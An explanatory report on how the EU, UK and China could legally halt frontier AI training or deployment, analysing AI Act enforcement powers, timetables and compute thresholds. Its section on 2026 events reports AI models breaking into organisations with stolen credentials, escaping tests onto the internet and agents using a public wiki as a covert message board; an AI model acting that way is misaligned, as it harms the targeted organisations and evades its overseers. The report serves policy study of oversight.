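# Emergency authority to halt AI development in the EU, UK and China

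## What does it mean for a government to halt an AI project?

A government halts an artificial intelligence (AI) project when it gives a binding instruction to stop training, using or supplying an AI model. This report calls such an instruction a "halt order", which is not a statutory term. To issue one, the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and China would each have to draw on a different combination of powers, including product regulation, investment screening, cyber security rules, emergency legislation and, in China, the Communist Party's hold over companies. The projects that matter most are those building frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability yet achieved.

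A halt order is much narrower than the worldwide stop that much of the technical literature discusses. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states ban training above a set amount of computation, move their AI chips into monitored data centres and check on one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button". A single government can stop a single project without any of these measures, but this achieves less because competitors elsewhere carry on. People who oppose a general stop may still favour powers over individual projects. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in the same essay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*,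 he wanted regulators to be able to block particular releases, training runs or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model begins with a training run, a long computation on many chips. In pretraining, which usually takes up most of the run, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Shorter rounds of post-training then shape its behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. The run produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI work) to train, but only a small cluster of them to run. The weights of the leading openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It is therefore easier for a government to target a training run, which is large, fixed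 and power-hungry, than to track down the weights afterwards.

A government could halt a training run by ordering the developer or the owner of the data centre, which is often a different company, to stop the computation. Developers save copies of the model at intervals and can resume from the latest one, so the main losses are time and the cost of idle chips. But a partly trained model may already be useful to whoever holds a saved copy, which weakens the order. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as separate activities for an authority to restrict. A ban on large training runs alone would still let a developer keep improving a finished model.

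Testing begins during training and continues after it. Staff and outside evaluators examine what the model can do, sometimes by having it attack computer systems. A government could forbid a dangerous test or require that it be isolated from the internet. Stopping all testing would be a strange choice, because test results provide much of the evidence a government would use to decide whether to halt anything else.

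Developers also use new models internally to write code and help with research on the next model, often before releasing them to customers. Barnett is especially worried about this stage because a model that can automate AI research could drive rapid progress without another large training run to detect. An order against internal use would have to govern what employees do on their employer's own machines, and outsiders would struggle to notice a breach. Much existing law also applies only at a later stage. For example, most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a model first being supplied in the EU.

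Developers release models in two ways, and a government can undo one far more fully than the other. Some developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so they can switch the model off for everyone within hours. Others, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, publish weights for anyone to download. A government could order these companies to stop distributing copies, but it could not recall the ones already downloaded. Barnett argues that deletion is a doubtful remedy even for a model that was never released, because a state may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

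Anthropic's slowdown in late 2026 illustrates how separable these stages are. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January, paused the general release of new advanced models, and set a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on future ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company's existing products stayed available throughout. A government could order any of these steps without the others.

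A government can also restrict the company's freedom to act without restricting the model itself. It might block a takeover, forbid the transfer of equipment or know-how abroad, suspend a director, or require official consent for major decisions. These measures don't directly stop a computation, but they can let someone the government trusts decide whether to stop it.

If a model has stayed where its developer put it, the engineering is seldom the hard part of halting a project. The government first has to find out that the run is happening, and then needs the legal authority to stop it. Barnett and colleagues rate inspections and controls at data centres as technologically ready, while tracking features built into chips still lack working prototypes. They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that is confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut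 down one that had spread across personal computers.

### The powers a state can use

Ordinary regulatory powers rest on standing legislation. A regulator investigates, usually hears the company's side, and may then order changes or impose fines. Companies can see the rules in advance, and the procedure takes time. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is one example. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described it as bringing data centres within cyber security rules and requiring reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The legislation that Amodei proposes is another example. As Diario TI summarises it, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models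 that passed certain capability thresholds but lacked safeguards to match, though the essay gives no values for the thresholds.

National-security powers give the decision to ministers or security officials, who can often act quickly and keep their reasons secret. For example, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that gave no details of the security concern. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the finding minor but complied. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to the CADE Project's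 *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

A government can use emergency powers only while a defined emergency lasts. They let it do things that ordinary law does not, such as take over property or make rules without the legislature's prior approval. The threshold is harder to meet for an AI project than for a visible emergency such as a flood or an epidemic. To halt a training run that has harmed nobody, a government would have to persuade its lawyers, and perhaps a court, that a forecast of harm can amount to an emergency.

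Governments can also put informal pressure on companies. On 28 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and pressed both on the pace of progress. His office said that he would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days and had asked AI companies to be open about their work. A telephone call can be arranged quickly and needs no legal basis, but it binds nobody. If a company gives way, the courts may have no formal decision to review. In China it is harder to distinguish informal pressure from a binding order.

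### Where the companies and the chips are

Most leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company. Mistral, the best-known developer in the EU, is based in Paris. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, and ByteDance and Moonshot are based in Beijing.

The chips may be far from the company's head office. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and the United States has more of this capacity than any other country. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London can start a job on Google's machines abroad. A British order might bind the London company and its staff, but British officials could not switch off a data centre in Iowa themselves.

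A state can generally enforce its orders only against people, companies and property within its reach. If the developer is American, a European government can restrict sales of the model to local customers and act against any local data centres and the developer's local offices and assets, but a training run in the United States would continue. Banning local sales would not prevent all harm either, because an attacker abroad could still use the model against people in Britain. The British government has argued that a domestic shutdown would achieve little.

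European customers are vulnerable to decisions made in Washington. The June directive cut off users in Britain as well as the United States, and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said it raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian site am.ee (*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*). European governments also cannot count on Washington to stop a project they fear. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

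### Why the question became practical in 2026

Several events in the second half of 2026 gave governments reason to ask what they could stop. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what followed: Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations; Meta reported a breach by its Muse model after a misconfigured test gave it internet access; and Google reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* judged that the consequences had not been significant by the end of November, so the incidents are better evidence of weak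 containment than of great damage. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns, and Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, saying that no incident had prompted it. On the same day Burnham warned a parliamentary committee about systems that could build themselves without human control. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Its experts described themselves as "highly uncertain" but wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times (2026), in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, also quoted the institute as saying there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

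### Three test cases

The same power can be strong against one kind of project and useless against another, so it helps to try each on fixed examples.

Case A is a domestic company training an unreleased model: Google DeepMind for the UK, Mistral for the EU, DeepSeek for China. Laws about products fit this case badly, because there is no product on the market and no injured customer. Officials also may not know how far the training run has got. Yet if Barnett is right that containing a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training, this is the case where an order would do the most good. The British example is more complicated, because a dispute over machines that Alphabet owns abroad would soon raise the problems of dealing with a foreign developer.

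Case B is a domestic company whose model is already on sale. Regulators have more to examine, including a product, its users and perhaps evidence of harm, but they also face more resistance. Anthropic complained in June that a narrow flaw should not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A halt disrupts businesses that depend on the model, and if the developer has published the weights, it will not remove the copies already in circulation.

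In Case C, a foreign company sells its model locally, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in Britain and the EU. The government can close its market to the company, but the company can keep training and selling elsewhere. This case matters less in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models on the mainland.

Seven questions apply to every power:

- Trigger: what has to happen before the power becomes available, and is a prediction of harm enough?
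- Target: does the order bind the developer, the data-centre owner, the seller or the parent company, and which activity does it stop?
- Decision-maker: can one minister or regulator act alone, or do other bodies have to agree?
- Time: how long does it take to reach a binding order, as opposed to opening an investigation?
- Penalty: what happens to a company that disobeys, and would the sum trouble a firm of that size?
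- Duration: when does the order lapse, and can the government renew it?
- Review: who can suspend or overturn the order, and does it stay in force during the challenge?

A reported way round a model's safeguards triggered the June directive, which targeted access by foreign nationals and took effect on the day it arrived. Anthropic's statement mentions no penalty, end date or route of appeal, though Scripps News reported at the end of November that the company had since updated both its Fable and Mythos models.

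## What can the European Commission order under the AI Act?

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, direct powers over frontier models. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's supply in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Since August 2026 the Commission's own procedural rules have also allowed it to order temporary measures, called interim measures, before it makes a final decision in a case. These powers all concern supply, and the Act largely excludes research and development before a model reaches the market.

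The Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the product itself, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also deal with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to these models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the examples.

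Article 88 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, and the Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. National regulators may ask the Commission to act against a model but cannot use these powers themselves.

### From a warning to an evaluation

A case might begin with the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment ERA Portal Austria reported in June (*Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). Under Article 90, as the European Commission publishes it, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if no one has been harmed yet. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then informs the AI Board, made up of member state representatives,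 and may use its powers to investigate, but doesn't have to.

The Commission can also act without an alert. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with AI developers and another for firms that build products on another provider's model. Members of the public have fewer ways to report problems, because the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

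Under Article 91, the Commission may request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Before making a request, it may hold formal talks with the provider, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue". A provider that ignores the request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine.

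If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate systemic risk, whether or not it suspects a breach. It must consult the Board first, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the procedural rules adopted on 20 July 2026, access can include source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the testers did, and may set minimum speeds so that the provider cannot hinder the tests. Each access decision has its own deadline, but neither the Act nor the procedural rules set a maximum length for an evaluation.

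### A request with a fine behind it

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict the supply of its model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The Act attaches no such condition to a recall. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a recall without first evaluating the model, but it would then struggle to show that the recall was necessary.

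The structured dialogue is optional here too. But Article 94 gives model providers the same right to be heard that manufacturers have under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products on sale. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" corrective measures, but not switch off a model itself. Officials and lawyers often describe this power in stronger terms. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) refers to "requiring" corrective measures.

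Article 101, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can avoid this by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission may then close the matter with a formal decision that makes the commitments binding, which can give them a firmer legal form than its original request.

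A large company could find it cheaper to pay a single fine than to obey an order to stop selling in the EU. The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a hypothetical but plausible company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, the largest possible fine would be €600 million, while leaving the EU would cost €4 billion in annual sales. The limit is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a company that is growing quickly.

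Paying a fine does not make a company's refusal to comply lawful. If the company kept refusing, the Commission could open new proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, the five-year period for imposing a fine for continuing conduct starts only when that conduct ends. A second fine is therefore plausible, although the Act has no scale of fines for repeated refusals.

Periodic penalty payments, which mount up until a company obeys, would be the more natural tool, but neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation clearly gives the Commission power to impose them. Article 101 mentions them in a sentence about how to calculate fines, and the regulation sets time limits for collecting them.

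Commercial pressure might matter more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that the bigger risk for a company was an instruction to stop using a system until it could prove compliance. A bank or hospital may not want to depend on a model whose provider is openly defying the Commission.

A developer could comply fully with an Article 93 request and still sell the model outside the EU, use it internally and train its successor. The Act defines "making available on the market" as commercial supply on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). It defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. For a system, withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall means returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer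 that hosts its own model could do the equivalent by cutting off European customers, but a developer could not retrieve or disable copies of published weights.

### Urgent interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a power closer to a halt order. Before it opens fining proceedings, the Commission may "by decision, order interim measures" against a model provider, including one that prevents the model from being made available on the market. It must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

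Danger alone is therefore not enough. In practice, this condition may be easy to meet for the most capable models, because their providers' duty to deal with systemic risk is so broad. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, the Commission could fairly argue that its provider had not reduced the risk adequately. That would be harder to argue if the danger were unexpected and the provider had tested the model carefully.

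The regulation sets no time limit on interim measures and has no rule on renewing them. Its minimum period for written observations applies to preliminary findings in a fining case, which come after an interim measure. Article 101 does not list failure to comply with an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the underlying breach instead.

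The legal basis for this power is also open to question, and a court would have to settle it. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act. One lets it set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the other lets it set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. Taking a model off the market is not obviously a procedural detail, and the regulation's introductory recitals do not explain the power. A provider would probably argue that the Commission gave itself a power that Parliament and the Council of the EU had not granted. The Commission could answer that temporary protective measures are part of running a case properly, and that a committee of member states approved the text.

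The Commission's draft already contained the interim measures, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that the Commission published the draft in March and took comments until 9 April. The final version gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

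### Products built on models

AI systems are subject to market surveillance, in which officials check products on sale and can have them corrected, restricted, withdrawn or recalled. National authorities do most of this work. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if the product law for its sector sets a shorter limit.

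If the company does not act in time, the authority provisionally restricts or prohibits the system on its national market. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. The objection period does not delay the measure. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other national authorities must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

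Regulation 2019/1020 has a stricter rule for a product that presents a "serious risk", meaning one whose likelihood and severity of harm call for rapid intervention. Authorities must ensure the product is withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk, or prohibit its supply. They must also tell the Commission immediately. They can act before hearing the company if a hearing would take too long, but must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A risk can be serious even if its effects are not immediate, which could help an authority that fears a slow-developing harm.

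In late 2026 the national route has limited scope. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex, the risk procedure covers high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, authorities will find it easier to act against a prohibited system than against a high-risk one, such as a badly designed recruitment tool.

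The Omnibus also moved supervision of many of the most important AI systems to the Commission's AI Office. Under Article 75 in the European Commission's amended text, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot. It is also the sole supervisor of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which fall under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise systems that a company builds on an unrelated company's model, as well as excepted systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

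A national authority that suspects a breach by one of the transferred systems can ask the AI Office to look into it, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Before it prohibits, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, the Office has to notify the authority for the market concerned. Article 75 calls these measures decisions, so the AI Office may have a firmer power over a developer's chatbot than the Commission has over the model inside it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people when it investigates these systems.

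### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's law firm represents model providers, so his account draws on direct experience. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline a simple request in cases about AI systems. But a model provider that declines risks a fine, because Article 101 makes failure to comply with an Article 91 request a ground for one.

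One set of questions covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq writes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received these questions. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not said as of mid-September whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

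A more pressing case arose on 5 September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 11 September Regnier raised the possibility of recalls.

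As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 request, an interim measure or a fine. It may have acted in private, and four months is a short time for a new regulator. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

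The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. An order to withdraw an American frontier model would affect more of the economy than that fine and would probably provoke at least as strong a reaction.

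### A timetable for Case B

Suppose Mistral sells access to a model it hosts itself. On Monday 11 January 2027, the scientific panel warns that people are using the model to break into hospital computers. The fastest path uses an interim measure, and the normal path goes through every stage. The law fixes very few of the intervals, so most of the dates below are assumptions about how quickly a motivated or an ordinary administration would work.

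| Path | Date in 2027 | Step | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 11 January | Panel sends its alert | Starting point |
| Fastest | 13 January | AI Office informs the Board and starts drafting | Estimate; the duty to inform is statutory, with no waiting period |
| Fastest | 25 January | Commission orders interim measures | Estimate |
| Fastest | 26 January | Mistral cuts off EU customers | Estimate; the decision would set the deadline |
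| Normal | 11 January | Panel sends its alert | Starting point |
| Normal | 18 January | AI Office informs the Board and Commission requests documents | Estimate |
| Normal | 15 February | Mistral answers | Estimate; the Commission sets the deadline |
| Normal | 1 March | AI Office consults the Board and Commission requests access to the model | Estimate; consultation is statutory, its length is not |
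| Normal | 15 March | Mistral gives access | Estimate; the access decision sets the deadline |
| Normal | 10 May | AI Office finishes its evaluation | Estimate |
| Normal | 7 June | Structured dialogue and hearing end | Estimate; normally includes a statutory minimum of ten working days to be heard |
| Normal | 14 June | Commission requests withdrawal | Estimate |
| Normal | 28 June | Mistral withdraws the model | Estimate; the request would set the deadline |

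On these assumptions, the fastest path takes about two weeks and the normal path 24 weeks. Two weeks is probably optimistic for a first attempt, because the Commission would have to assemble evidence of a breach, satisfy its lawyers that the interim power is sound, and accept the political consequences. After gaining its powers, the Commission took at least 22 days to send requests for information, which are much less contentious. But no minimum waiting period applies to urgent decisions, and the Commission might already have been investigating the model before the alert arrived.

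As a middle course, the Commission could skip the evaluation and request withdrawal under Article 93 after a ten-working-day hearing period, or sooner if it could justify the urgency. This would rest on the Act itself and avoid the doubts about the implementing regulation, but it would be a request to Mistral rather than an order.

The normal procedure is also easy to lengthen, because a company can ask for more time and the Commission may agree if the extension would not harm the investigation. If Mistral refused to withdraw the model on 28 June, the Commission would have to prepare preliminary findings before it could fine the company. If it sent them on 26 July, Mistral would have until at least 16 August to reply, because the statutory minimum is 21 days, and its lawyers could ask to see the file. A fine before the end of 2027 would be fast, and the model could remain on sale in the meantime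 unless the Commission had also ordered interim measures.

The national route would apply if the problem lay in a product that another company had built on Mistral's model. If a national authority had finished its evaluation and ordered a correction on 11 January, it could give the company until 1 February at the latest, the statutory limit of 15 working days. It could then immediately ban the product on its own market. That could be faster than the Commission's normal path, but Mistral could keep supplying the model to everyone else.

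## Does the AI Act reach a model that is still in training?

The AI Act only partly covers a model that is still in training. It may require a developer to tell the Commission about a large training run, but no provision clearly lets the Commission stop one. The law is unclear because some provisions exclude research and development before release, while under others, developers of the most capable models are expected to manage risk from the start of training. The position also changes if a company uses an unreleased model for its own work.

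### What the Act excludes

Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying a model or system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use, either to a customer or for the developer's own use in the EU.

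This exclusion does not exempt developers from other EU law, including data protection law, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer that runs an unreleased agent on the live internet might therefore bring that test within the Act, though not the training run that produced the agent.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has a similar gap, since it leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(6) adds an exclusion that can last for a model's whole life, but only if the developer built the model and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university could rely on this exclusion for a model it built to study how neural networks store facts, but a company could hardly do so for a general model that it also planned to sell.

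### Case A: Mistral's unreleased model

Suppose Mistral is a month into pretraining a new model and has given nobody outside the company access. The Commission's powers apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, so it would have to get past several obstacles:

1. Article 3(63) suggests that the unfinished model is not yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense.
2. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Mistral is a provider of its existing models, but arguably not of this one.
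3. Article 2(8) excludes the training itself, as development before release.
4. The restrictions, withdrawals and recalls available under Article 93 concern supply, and Mistral is not supplying the model to anyone.

The answer could be different if Mistral were doing further training on a model it had already released. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run" and count any later development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model. If Mistral gave a released model more post-training, that model would already be on the market, so the pre-release exclusion would no longer apply. The Commission could then examine the new training under Mistral's duty to manage the model's risks. For models released before 2 August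 2025, however, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### A model used only for the company's own research

Now suppose that Mistral finishes the model but does not release it. Engineers in Paris use it through an internal coding tool to write training software and design experiments for its successor. Researchers call this internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The paper also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

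In an analysis revised in May 2026, Pistillo concludes that the Act plausibly covers most internal deployment, though he calls the question open. His most persuasive argument starts from the coding tool, an AI system that Mistral has put into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (text at Mishcon de Reya), a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The model could therefore be on the market even if it has no customers.

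The same recital contains an exemption that Mistral might claim for its coding tool. It covers models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly limits the exemption to models without systemic risk. The 2025 guidelines are less explicit. One of their examples of placing a model on the market is internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU, and this example does not mention systemic risk.

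Mistral's better defence is that a model used only for research before release is not a general-purpose AI model, and so cannot be one with systemic risk. Pistillo would answer that the research exception ends when the company places the model on the market, and that putting the coding tool into service counts as doing so. The argument is circular, because whether internal research use counts as placing the model on the market depends on how far the research exception extends, and the exception lasts only until the model is on the market.

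The legal status of recital 97 also helps Mistral. Article 2(1) covers companies that put systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. The rule connecting the two is in the recital, and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. Pistillo suggests an alternative reading that relies less on the recital, in which "placing on the market" could include supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. He draws this from an EU law on products linked to deforestation, but concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

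He also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal tools built on weaker models but not those built on the strongest. This is less convincing, because a tool built on a general-purpose model is still an AI system and could be covered as one. But with the exclusion, the Commission would lose its duties and powers over the model itself, which matter more for a halt.

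Mistral might argue that the work is scientific research, which Article 2(6) excludes from the Act. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. To draw the line, he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research. Product research under REACH can extend to pilot plants and full-scale production. By analogy, Article 2(6) might exempt a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively so that they can study it, but it would not exempt a model used to improve the training of commercial models.

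Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on a vast scale, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A company may also begin a project as basic science and later use the results in a product. Even so, Mistral would struggle to show that it had developed a general-purpose model solely for science.

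American developers could face the same question if staff in their European offices used an unreleased model. Pistillo suggests the Act might even apply when a company runs an internal system abroad and sends the system's research to staff in the EU.

If the Commission established that internal use was a form of supply, it could argue that an Article 93 request to withdraw the model also required Mistral to stop using it internally. Mistral would lose a research tool, but that alone would not stop the training run for the successor, which its engineers could continue without the tool.

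### When a training run crosses the threshold

The strongest duties in the Act apply to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating the total:

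C = N × L × H × U

C is the computation, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. For the H100, a widely used AI chip, the guidelines use a maximum of 989 trillion operations per second and assume that it achieves half of this. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day and cross the threshold after 23 days. At 35% of the maximum, they would take 33 days. With 100,000 chips running at 50%, it would take about 56 hours.

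The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the model's design. For a standard large language model, the computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Developers must count the computation used for pretraining, later fine-tuning and generating private training data, including data they discard. They do not have to count testing, failed experiments or the training of a large "teacher" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one. A company could therefore keep a very powerful teacher in-house and release a smaller model whose own total stayed below 10²⁵. The Commission could still classify the smaller model based on its capabilities, but it could not rely on the presumption.

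Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can apply before training starts, because providers reserve chips well in advance. Under the guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total training compute before they begin the main pretraining run.

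Suppose Mistral decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, starting on 1 March. The full run would use about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. On the Commission's interpretation, Mistral should notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before the run starts. The run would cross the threshold on 24 March and end on 30 May.

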